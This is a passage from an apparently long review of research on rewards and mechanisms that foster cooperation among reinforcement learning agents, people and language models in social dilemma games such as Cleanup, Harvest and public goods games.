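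Wang and colleagues conclude that Cleanup needs only a simple rule, under which an agent finds it rewarding when other agents are rewarded. They suggest that Harvest may need a more complex rule to keep other agents from taking too many apples.

A calculation with made-up weights shows how opposite signs could do this. Let $x$ be the group's average recent earnings. A rule with one active unit might be $u = 0.1x$. A rule with two opposing units might be

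$$u = 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4).$$

The second unit has a bias of −4, so it stays at zero until average earnings exceed 4.

| Pace of eating | Average recent earnings | Reward with one unit | Reward with opposing units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody eats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One apple every 20 steps | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One apple every 10 steps | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One apple every 5 steps | 8 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

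With opposing units, an agent values the group's gains only up to a point. Once the group eats faster than one apple per agent every 10 steps, the intrinsic reward starts to fall and eventually becomes a penalty. The average includes the agent's own apples, so the agent has a reason to eat more slowly as well as to stop the others.

### What the signs leave open

The signs alone do not show that the Harvest networks worked this way, because different weights can compute the same function. If both units output $x$, then $v = (2, -1.5)$ gives the reward $2x - 1.5x = 0.5x$, and $v = (0.5, 0)$ gives the same reward. Agents would learn the same thing from both networks, even though one has the pattern that evolved in Harvest and the other has the pattern that evolved in Cleanup.

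Even when all the weights on earnings are positive, opposite signs in $v$ can also make the reward depend on how an agent's earnings compare with those of its co-players. Suppose one unit weights the agent's own earnings by 0.1 and each co-player's by 0.3, while the other unit has these weights reversed. With $v = (1, -1)$, the agent loses 0.2 for each point it has recently earned and gains 0.2 for each point a co-player has earned. With $v = (-1, 1)$, the same network rewards an agent for earning more than the others.

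The biases somewhat support the paper's interpretation. A turning point like the one in the table requires a unit that stays at zero while earnings are low, so that unit needs a negative bias. If the Harvest biases also had opposite signs, one of them was negative. But the unit with the negative bias must also have the negative output weight. Otherwise the reward falls at first and rises only when agents eat quickly.

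The near-zero weight in Cleanup is easier to interpret, though it has a similar problem. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its output weight by ten leaves the reward unchanged, so a unit with a tiny output weight can still matter if its incoming weights are large. Wang and colleagues plotted the output weights and biases but not the incoming weights. If one unit was idle, the other could only reward or penalise everyone's earnings, because its incoming weights were positive. Only rewarding them would encourage cleaning, so the Cleanup rule was probably close to a partial team reward.

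They attribute the lack of a pattern in the incoming weights to random matchmaking. An agent's second co-player is no different on average from its third, so weighting them differently gives no evolutionary advantage. This does not explain why the agent's own earnings, which always come first in the input, received no special weight.

Plotting each network's reward against a range of earnings would settle most of these questions. Researchers could also switch off one unit in a Harvest network and see whether the group starts to overharvest. Wang and colleagues reported neither test. The networks in a population are also altered copies of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate evolutionary runs would be.

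### How much of its reward an agent can keep

Harvest groups can also cooperate under a rule that has no turning point. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, describe a contract called reward exchange. Every agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other $n-1$ agents. Agent $i$ ends up with

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j .$$

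As with the reward shares in D3C, giving a token in the five-player public goods game changes the giver's reward by $0.6 - s$, where $s$ is the share of their own reward that players keep. If $s$ is below 0.6, each player therefore does best by contributing its whole token, whatever the others do. Willis and colleagues use the term "self-interest level" for the largest share agents can keep while cooperation is still in their interest. In this game it is $r/n$, where $r$ is the multiplication factor and $n$ is the number of players, so with $r = 3$ it falls from 0.6 with five players to 0.3 with ten. When $s = 1/n$, everyone receives the group's average reward, which is a team reward. The self-interest level in a social dilemma can't be lower than $1/n$, and it is often higher.

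Sharing discourages taking in a similar way. Willis and colleagues give the example of villagers who log a common forest and agree to give away part of their wood. Each villager then gains less by felling an extra tree. Sparing a tree also becomes more worthwhile, because the villager will receive a share of what the others cut later.

In a commons game, suppose that picking an apple early deprives the group of $k$ later apples, which the $n$ agents would have divided equally. Under reward exchange, if each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward, picking the apple early changes the picker's reward by $s - k/n$. With five agents and $k = 3$, agents wait if they keep less than 0.6 of their own rewards, as in the public goods game.

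Harvest is more complicated because $k$ depends on how many apples are left in the patch. Taking one of many apples barely reduces what the group can harvest later, while taking the last one stops any more from growing there. Five agents that each keep half their reward would spare every apple for which $k$ is above 2.5 and take the others. The group would do best if they spared every apple for which $k$ is above 1, but for that they would each have to keep only about a fifth of their reward.

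The returns to a public good can vary too. In an example from the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, contributions up to a threshold have a higher multiplier than contributions beyond it. If the first half of each token triples and the second half only doubles, five players who keep 0.5 of their reward will each contribute half a token. They will contribute the whole token only if they keep less than 0.4. In both kinds of game, the self-interest level depends on the cooperative act that benefits the group least.

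Who benefits from cooperation also matters. The 2023 paper compares two prisoner's dilemmas with three players. In both, a player gains 1 by defecting, while cooperating gives others a total of 3. The two co-players split the 3 equally in one game, while in the other it all goes to the next player in a circle. If players must share equally with everyone, they can keep 0.6 of their reward in either game. If they can choose whom to share with, players in the circle can keep 0.75, because each needs to reward only the player who helps it.

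In Cleanup, cleaning the river helps everyone who eats apples, so targeted sharing would probably do little to reduce how much reward agents need to share. In a version of Harvest with separate patches, an agent might need to share only with those who use the same patch. Willis and colleagues suggest looking for such reductions in complex games but have not yet measured them.

### The levels measured in three games

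Nobody can calculate the self-interest level of a grid world from its payoffs, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They started with policies that had learned to act selfishly, which makes the test harder, and then gradually lowered the share of its reward that each agent kept. After each reduction, the agents trained for another 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. The estimated level is the largest share at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best total.

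The table shows the mean total reward over five training runs for seven agents, with standard deviations in brackets, for the shares closest to the threshold:

| Share each agent keeps | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | – |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 (504) |

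Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. At a level of 0.29, an agent keeps 29% of its reward and gives each of the six others about 12%, so it values its own apples about two and a half times as much as any one co-player's.

These ranges do not show that the public goods game needs more sharing. Willis and colleagues counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the Clean Up total at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, both games would have a level between 0.29 and 0.33.

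The games differ more clearly in how the group's total responds to sharing. In Commons Harvest, the total nearly doubles as the share falls from 0.33 to 0.29, and the spread between runs shrinks to about a quarter of its size. All five groups had recovered at 0.29, while some were still exhausting the apples at 0.33. In Clean Up, the total rises more gradually, probably because agents can clean a little more or a little earlier. Even the selfish policies tended to clean the river, but the cooperative ones started when it was less polluted.

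Sharing also rewards agents that specialise in cleaning. Suppose seven agents each keep 0.25 of their rewards and share the rest. One only cleans, while the other six eat 4,600 apples in equal parts. After the exchange, the cleaner receives 575 and the others about 671 each. Without it, the cleaner would receive nothing and the others about 767 each. Giving weight to others' rewards can also make an agent clean, but leaves it with no apples of its own.

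Willis and colleagues also tested agents that had learned the game without other agents present. Groups trained at the measured self-interest level did best in both games, ahead of groups with a team reward, probably because agents can more easily tell which of their actions worked when more of their reward depends on those actions. Agents that kept slightly more of their own reward than the measured level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The measured level is therefore enough to lead selfish agents out of a bad outcome, but agents without selfish habits may be able to keep more of their reward and still cooperate.

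The third game, Externality Mushrooms, failed the test for a social dilemma. Red mushrooms give 1 point to the agent that eats them, green ones give the group 2 points to share, and blue ones give 3 points to the other agents. Reward exchange slightly lowered the total in this game.

Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a selfish agent gains by eating green mushrooms, because the others will later eat the new ones and share the points with it. Agents that trained in the full group from the start didn't discover this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents did learn it when the researchers added players one at a time, since a green mushroom brings the eater more points in a smaller group. The agents already had a selfish reason to eat green mushrooms, so they needed an easier way to learn this rather than a different reward.

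### One objective for both games

If agents give up their private rewards entirely, the same objective can work in Cleanup and Harvest. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained all agents to maximise

$$J = \sum_i U_\alpha(\nu + V_i), \qquad U_\alpha(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \alpha \neq 1 \\[2mm] \ln x & \alpha = 1. \end{cases}$$

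Here $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $\nu$ is a small positive constant. Network engineers use the same formula to divide bandwidth among users. At $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives the group's total expected return, and as $\alpha$ grows, it gives more weight to the worst-off agent. Suppose one agent expects a return of 100 and another expects 400. If $\nu$ is negligible, an extra apple for the poorer agent counts twice as much as one for the richer agent at $\alpha = 0.5$, four times as much at 1, and eight times as much at 1.5.

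Every tested method learned to harvest sustainably in Harvest, including the versions with a plain team reward. Higher values of $\alpha$ generally made returns more equal in both games. The fair versions seemed to collect slightly more than the plain team reward versions in Harvest, with a minimal difference in Cleanup. Training became less stable when $\alpha$ was above 1, because it depended heavily on whichever agent was learning worst. One of the two new algorithms had sharp drops in Cleanup at $\alpha = 1.5$. The shaded bands in the plots show variation within a stretch of training, not between runs, so they are of little use for judging how reliable the small differences are.

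This is evidence that games don't always need separate rewards. But Xu and colleagues removed the conflict of interest before training began, so no agent could gain by letting the others do the work. Their method also requires rewards to be positive, which rules out fines, and requires agents to see the whole state of the game.

Agents that still pursue their own interests need a reward that adds the incentives their game lacks. The contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues are the most direct example. The Cleanup contract rewards an agent for removing waste, which otherwise earns it nothing, while the Harvest contract penalizes an agent for eating isolated apples, which otherwise mostly harms the others.

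### Sharing out the cleaning

A group in Cleanup can earn a high total reward while a few agents do all the work, so it matters whether the designer also wants an even split. Two 2026 studies by Víctor Gallego examined this with agents controlled by written programs instead of trained policies.

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had a language model write a Python program that controls ten agents. The model then revised the program three times, receiving feedback before each revision. The feedback was either the average reward alone or the average reward plus measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In Cleanup, the extra measures raised efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 1.14 to 1.37 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Gathering, they made almost no difference. Each condition had only three runs, and the two conditions' results overlapped in Cleanup.

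Gallego's explanation is that a low total in Cleanup can have opposite causes. If too few agents clean, the apples stop growing, and if too many do, few are left to eat. In this version, every cleaning shot also subtracts a point. The average reward can be the same in both cases, although one needs more cleaning and the other less. Sustainability and equality can distinguish the two cases, because too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality. Gathering doesn't have this ambiguity, since the agents mainly have to avoid interfering with each other. A reward learned from rankings by total harvest could have the same problem in Cleanup.

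The follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), also automated the design of the system in which the language model writes its programs. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, could change the instructions, the feedback, the library of helper functions and the number of revisions. It kept a change only if the resulting programs scored higher on a fixed target, either efficiency or the return of the worst-off agent.

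| Game and model | Target | Efficiency | Equality | Return of worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini | Efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Cleanup, Sonnet | Efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Cleanup, Sonnet | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |
| Gathering, Gemini | Efficiency | 2.49 | 0.98 | 582 |
| Gathering, Sonnet | Efficiency | 2.52 | 0.96 | 576 |

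In Cleanup with Gemini, targeting the worst-off agent instead of efficiency raised equality from 0.55 to 0.98 and lowered efficiency by only 1%. With Sonnet, efficiency fell by 18%, apparently because that model had more trouble programming the necessary coordination. In Gathering, returns were nearly equal even though the coding agent aimed only for efficiency.

When efficiency was the target in Cleanup, the programs made some agents clean permanently, and these agents finished with large losses. When the worst-off agent was the target, the coding agent introduced a way of sharing the work in all four runs. Three runs used a rota based on each agent's number and the time. For example, with ten agents, three cleaning places and shifts of 50 steps, each agent would clean for 150 of every 500 steps. In the fourth run, all agents switched together between cleaning and eating, depending on how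 much waste was in the river. None of the four runs that targeted efficiency produced a similar way of sharing the work.

Aiming for equality can also fail badly. Gallego gave the same targets to GEPA, a program that improves only a language model's instructions. In one run with Sonnet, where the target was how well the worst-off agent did, all the agents cleaned and none ate, so equality was a perfect 1.00 but efficiency was −2.87.

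These results are more about coordination than selfishness. As Gallego points out, a single program ran all the agents, so none could decide to skip its shift. The coding agent also redesigned prompts and feedback, not rewards. The evidence on commons games is weak too, because apples in Gathering reappear after a fixed time no matter how many the agents have eaten, so agents can waste time fighting but cannot exhaust the supply. The experiments do show that some of the best strategies known for Cleanup are very unequal, so a designer who wants an even split has to make it part of the goal.

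### When agents don't know which game they are in

A reward that suits one game can do harm in another, and agents may not know which game they are playing. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, using pairs of agents in a public goods game. Each agent has 4 coins to keep or contribute, and the multiplication factor changes from one pairing to the next. At a factor of 0.5, half of any contribution is lost, and both players do best if neither contributes. At 1.5, the game is a social dilemma. At 3.5, each contributed coin returns 1.75 coins to the giver, so even a selfish player should contribute.

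The agents saw the factor either exactly or with random noise that had a standard deviation of 2. With that much noise, an agent whose true factor is 0.5 will see a value above 2 almost a quarter of the time, which suggests that contributing is in its own interest. The table shows how often agents contributed after training, averaged over 20 runs:

| Multiplication factor | Factor known | Factor uncertain | Uncertain, with intrinsic reward |
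|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 45% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 78% |

Uncertainty made agents contribute much less in the games where contributing helps the group. The 78% contribution rate in the dilemma with a known factor is unusual, since selfish agents should learn not to contribute. Simpler Q-learners, which stored a separate estimate for each game, did learn not to. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the neural networks may have carried over this behavior from the many games in which contributing increases an agent's own reward. Part of the drop to 16% may therefore come from agents no longer making a mistake that happened to help the group.

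The intrinsic reward in the last column is the payoff an agent would get if its partner behaved as it does. It had a weight of 90%, and the actual payoff had 10%. This weighting is close to Alger and Weibull's partly moral preference with a degree of morality of 0.9. The intrinsic reward restored some of the lost cooperation, but it also made agents contribute more at a factor of 0.5, where contributing is wasteful.

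The reward still left the pair better off overall across this mix of games. A contribution of 4 coins changes the pair's total by −2 in the wasteful game (a factor of 0.5), by +2 in the dilemma (1.5) and by +10 in the cooperative game (3.5). The extra contributions therefore cost the pair about 0.4 coins per decision in the wasteful game, but earned them about 0.6 in the dilemma and 3.8 in the cooperative game. If most games were wasteful, the same reward would leave the agents worse off.

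A reputation system, which marked agents as good or bad according to how they had treated others, also raised contributions, to 33% in the dilemma, 65% in the cooperative game and 22% in the wasteful one. All the games in this study involve contributing, so the study doesn't show what happens when agents cannot tell a public good from a commons. Orzan and colleagues plan to test such mechanisms in Cleanup and Harvest.

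### The games compared

| Game | Missing incentive | Reward that worked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-player public goods game | A giver gets back only 0.6 of each token | Keep less than 0.6 of one's reward and share the rest | Exact calculation |
| Cleanup | Cleaning earns nothing, and others eat the apples | A share of others' earnings; agents can keep 0.25 to 0.29 | Five training runs by Willis and colleagues; evolved weights of Wang and colleagues point the same way |
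| Cleanup with an even split of the work | A high total does not require taking turns | The worst-off agent's return as the target | Two runs per language model by Gallego, with one program for all agents and no learned reward |
| Harvest | The eater bears only part of the lost regrowth | A share of others' earnings; agents can keep 0.29 to 0.33 | Five training runs by Willis and colleagues |
| Harvest with evolved rewards | The same | A network with two opposing output weights | High returns for Wang and colleagues, but the function it computes is uncertain |
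| Externality Mushrooms | None, but the selfish benefit comes late | No new reward; adding players one at a time helped | Training runs and mixed groups tested by Willis and colleagues |
| Public goods game with an uncertain factor | Agents can't tell whether contributing pays | The payoff if the partner acted alike, a partial remedy | 20 runs by Orzan and colleagues, with more waste where contributing does not pay |

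## Tests with new partners, people and language models

Agents that train together learn both how a game works and how the other members of their group behave. Wang and colleagues, like most researchers who have trained agents on learned rewards, tested their agents only with partners they had trained with. A cooperative group may do worse when new members join, and a rule tuned on simulated players may not work on people.

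### Strangers in the group

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a suite of about 85 test scenarios. Researchers train a population of agents by any method, then place some of them in a game with background agents that were not part of their training. Using reinforcement learning to train the background agents made it possible to build many scenarios quickly. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the agents being tested should already have trained on the game, so that a poor result reflects the new background agents rather than an unfamiliar map.

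In the five-player public goods game, a scenario might pair four agents that always contribute with a stranger that never does. The four agents still contribute, but they earn less than they would if all five did.

Agents that learn from other agents' rewards are especially vulnerable to free-riders. If the reward rule makes giving worthwhile whatever the others do, an agent has no incentive to stop giving to a free-rider. Hughes and colleagues had already found that a selfish agent could exploit their inequity-averse agents in Cleanup.

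*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* cites the first Melting Pot study as evidence that most learning algorithms do not cooperate in Cleanup at all. Most of them therefore offer their partners no cooperation to exploit.

### A payout rule that people voted for

Researchers can change how a game pays people, but they cannot add an intrinsic reward to a person's motives. A payout rule is a shared reward function that uses real money. It works only while it is in force, like a central planner's payments.

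In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained such a payout rule for a four-player public goods game. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and the rule divided it among the players.

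They compared the learned rule with three standard ones. Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of its 10 coins, while the others contribute both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins:

| Rule | Shares depend on | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, all shares are equal | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
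| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, the game is an ordinary public goods game. Each contributed coin returns only 0.4 coins to its giver, and contributions fell over the ten rounds. The libertarian rule removes the dilemma because each coin returns 1.6 to its giver, but it preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute. The richer player, who in this example gets back half of its contribution, did not contribute more over time.

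The researchers trained their own rule in four steps:

1. They recorded thousands of games between people and trained neural networks to predict each person's next contribution. These networks served as virtual players.
2. They gave the virtual players a voting formula. A virtual player that received one endowment more in total under one rule than under another voted for the better-paying rule about 80% of the time.
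3. A reinforcement learning agent adjusted the payout rule to win as many of these votes as possible against a rival rule.
4. New people played under the resulting rule, and the researchers used their games to improve the virtual players before repeating the process.

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. When everyone started with the same number of coins, it rewarded contributions even more strongly than the libertarian rule. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this line of work, suggests that this helped people learn sooner that contributing paid off.

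New groups of four then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and voted on which to use for a final paid game. The chance of using each rule equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% of 740 |
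| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| Rule trained on rational virtual players | 57.2% of 736 |
| Human referees | 62.4% of 244 |

The learned rule's narrowest win was over the liberal egalitarian rule. With the most unequal endowments, 10 coins against 2, the learned rule got 47.4% of the votes, which was not reliably different from an even split.

The fourth rival shows why the researchers trained their rule on virtual players that imitated people. They trained the rival in the same way, but on virtual players that maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, the rival paid mainly the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. When endowments were equal, people liked the rival about as much as the rule trained on imitated players.

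The human referees were former players who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote they won. The payouts they made depended less on what players contributed, and they gave too little to poorer players who had contributed most of their coins.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a rule trained to win votes may favour a majority at a minority's expense. In their game, the richer player had some protection because it could stop contributing, but a minority whose contributions mattered less would not.

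### A rule for sharing out a common pool

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) studies a resource that can run out. Four players depend on a pool of 200 units. In each round, an allocation rule gives each player some units, and the player decides how many to keep and how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200, and it never recovers once it is empty.

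If the rule hands out a full pool, each player gets 50 units. The players can refill the pool if each returns about 36 and keeps 14. A player who keeps all 50 does much better in that round, but the pool drops to 150 even if the others return their 36. Players cooperate by giving, as in a public goods game, but the stock can collapse, as in a commons game. Players cannot take more than the rule allocates to them, so the game does not test restraint as Harvest does.

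The standard rules mix equal and proportional allocation. If $R_t$ is the size of the pool and $c_{i,t-1}$ is what player $i$ returned in the previous round, the player receives

$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}.$$

With $w=1$, everyone gets the same amount, so free-riders lose nothing until the pool runs low. With $w=0$, each player's allocation is proportional to what they returned. A player who returns nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, so they have nothing to return and get nothing in every later round.

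The researchers again trained virtual players on human games, but this time the learned rule maximised the total amount that players kept over the whole game. The network behind it also had a memory and could see the size of the pool. In the first test, 40 groups of four people played under each rule:

| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
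| Equal | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60%, none with all four players | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65%, more than half of them with all four players | Just over 0.2 |

Players kept about 150% more in total under the learned rule than under the proportional one. The pool did not last significantly longer, so the gain probably came from keeping more people in the game. Inequality was low under the equal rule because the pool usually collapsed and left everyone with little.

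The learned rule typically stopped giving to free-riders for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It treated players more equally when the pool was large and more strictly when it was small. The researchers copied this pattern in a simple formula, $w = (R_t/200)^{22}$, where $w$ is the share of the allocation divided equally. The high exponent makes the allocation almost proportional until the pool is nearly full. When the pool is 90% full, $w$ is about 10%, and when it is 97% full, $w$ is about half.

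In a second experiment, people kept about as much under this formula as under the learned rule, and shared it more equally. The researchers then retrained the learned rule on more human games and compared the two again, with 80 groups each. The retrained rule produced a higher total, but the formula still led to more equal shares. Players clearly preferred the formula, which they judged fairer and easier to understand. The researchers had explained the formula to players in the second experiment, which may have made it more popular in that experiment.

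The advantage also grew with experience. When groups played three games in a row, the total players kept rose from the first game to the third under the retrained rule and fell under the proportional rule.

The learned rules for the public fund and the common pool both pay people according to what they give and cut off free-riders. The fund rule also adjusts for how much each player could afford to contribute, while the pool rule adjusts for how much of the resource is left. None of Wang and colleagues' evolved reward networks received the state of the resource as an input, so they had to infer it from earnings, which can be misleading in Harvest.

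The rules also differed in popularity, probably because the researchers trained them for different goals. They trained the fund rule to maximise votes, and it won most of its elections. They trained the pool rule to maximise total earnings, and people preferred a simpler rule under which they earned the same or slightly less.

Both rules worked on people who had not taken part in training. This is good evidence that the rules generalise to new players, although the virtual players had learned from similar volunteers in the same game.

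### Cooperation among people who can be identified

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* tested people in Cleanup itself, without a payout rule to help them. The 120 participants played in fixed groups of five and earned half a penny per point. Each group played fourteen episodes of about two minutes. In seven episodes, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the remaining seven, the other players all looked alike and participants saw only their own bar.

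When people could identify one another, they cleaned significantly more and their groups earned significantly more. They also took turns cleaning instead of dividing the river into territories. Groups that took turns more consistently tended to earn more.

The researchers then trained 120 agents with an intrinsic reward for reputation:

$$u_i = -\alpha\max(\bar c - c_i,\,0) - \beta\max(c_i-\bar c,\,0).$$

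Here $c_i$ is a fading count of the steps on which agent $i$ has cleaned, and $\bar c$ is the group's average. The weight $\alpha$ was about 2.7 and $\beta$ about 0.18, so an agent whose count is 2 below the average loses about 5.4 points per step, while one whose count is 2 above loses about 0.36. The formula resembles inequity aversion, but it compares work instead of earnings.

Like the people, these agents cleaned more, earned more and took turns more when they could be identified. The effect of anonymity is partly built into the model, because the researchers simulated anonymity by adding heavy noise to the agents' information about who had cleaned. The turn-taking is more informative, because the agents could also have shared the cleaning equally by each working on a separate stretch of river, but they did not learn to. The researchers suggest that taking turns is easier to discover,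 because apples become scarcer soon after a cleaner leaves the river.

The study shows that the agents and the people respond similarly to anonymity. They never played together, so whether the agents would cooperate with people is untested. The reward also assumes everyone already agrees that cleaning is the right thing to do.

Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed that assumption in simpler two-player games on a grid. Each agent plays against four neighbours and then rates them. An agent whose reputation is $P_i$, between 0 and 1, learns from

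$$r_i = \beta\,r_i^{E} + (1-\beta)\,P_i\,r_i^{E}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, an agent that earns 4 learns from a reward of 4 if its reputation is perfect and 2 if its reputation is 0. Each agent learns which ratings to give by seeing how its neighbours' changed behaviour affects its own reward. This resembles the learned payments in LIO, except that the rater pays nothing. Ren and colleagues report that the method stabilises cooperation and leads cooperators to cluster. Oddly, the formula also means that a bad reputation makes an agent's loss smaller when its earnings are negative.

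### Language models need a reason to cooperate

Language models can play a game from a written description, without training on it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models were instructed to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game.

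In single games without further rules, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Defecting is the best choice for a player with those instructions, so this result doesn't show how the models would behave if a user asked them to be fair.

The researchers then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players:

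- Under repetition, the same players met again with an 80% chance after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players got new partners each round and could see what those partners had done before.
- Under mediation, players could let a mediator with a published plan act for them. A useful plan is to cooperate if everyone has delegated and to defect otherwise.
- Under contracts, players agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did.

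The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The table shows average scores, where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after a simulated selection process in which models that earned more became more common.

| Added rule | Score with an even mix of models | Score after selection |
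|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partners' own actions only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed the remaining cooperators when no rule was added, but it raised cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts. In theory, all the added rules can support full cooperation, so the weak results for reputation come from how the models play. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history.

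Reputation helped people in Cleanup much more than it helped the language models, but the people stayed with the same four partners for fourteen episodes, so they could benefit later from a partner's goodwill, as in a repeated game. The language models had to rely on a stranger's record and were matched with someone else in the next round.

### Language models in Cleanup and Harvest

*OpenSocialJax* tested eight newer models in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. In Cleanup, agents had to find out which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. In Harvest, they had to find out how apple colour and ripeness affected points and regrowth. Teams of five played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and kept notes between trials. The instructions again told each agent that only its own points counted.

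Most models did better after the first trial, but in the cleaning game fewer and fewer agents did most of the cleaning. The researchers measured this by the effective number of cleaners, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the cleaning. This number is 5 if five agents clean equally, and 2.5 if one does 60% and the other four do 10% each. The effective number declined over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that probably needed longer to learn how the tools worked.

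In the harvesting game, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept the trees productive much longer than the other teams, but their best trial was the second. From the third trial on, nearly all their agents concluded that someone else would take any apples they spared.

The researchers also formed teams of five different models. In the cleaning game, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two other models almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any team of identical models except the Claude team. Claude earned far less than it did in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned the least gained the most.

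In the harvesting game, Claude stopped waiting for apples to regrow, and the mixed team emptied the trees as quickly as the less careful teams had. One cooperative agent can clean a river for everyone but cannot protect apples that four others are eating. Each game was tested on only three maps, though the difference in results is what one would expect from the structure of the two games.

### Training language models on their own or shared reward

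Developers could train language models to be kinder, but Tewolde and colleagues object that this depends on companies and users wanting kind agents. Training for individual success may also undo that kindness. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models from several families in three two-player dilemmas, each model on its own reward. All of the models ended up playing greedily, including those that had started out more cooperative.

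In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. The players' private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine who values each coin at 10 points and who values it at 1. The players send each other a message and then state how many coins they want. If both always demand everything, they split the coins and average 27.5 points each. If they always leave the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50.

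The researchers also trained models on the sum of both players' rewards, which is a team reward, and with a method called Advantage Alignment. They then paired the models with one another. Each row shows how much a model earned per round against the partner in the column:

| Model trained on | Partner trained on own reward | Partner trained on summed reward | Partner trained with Advantage Alignment |
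|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed reward | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Models trained on the team reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other. But with a selfish partner, such a model earned 17.5 points while its partner earned 50.6, a weakness that does not show up in tests with familiar partners.

Advantage Alignment keeps each model's own reward but changes how it learns from it. An action's advantage is how much better the result is than expected. If $A_t^1$ and $A_t^2$ are the advantages of player 1's action for player 1 and its partner, player 1 learns from

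$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\,A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1.$$

The sum measures how well player 1 has done recently. If player 1 has done well, the added term reinforces actions that help the partner, and if it has done badly, the term discourages them. The model therefore learns to return good treatment and punish greed, somewhat like tit-for-tat.

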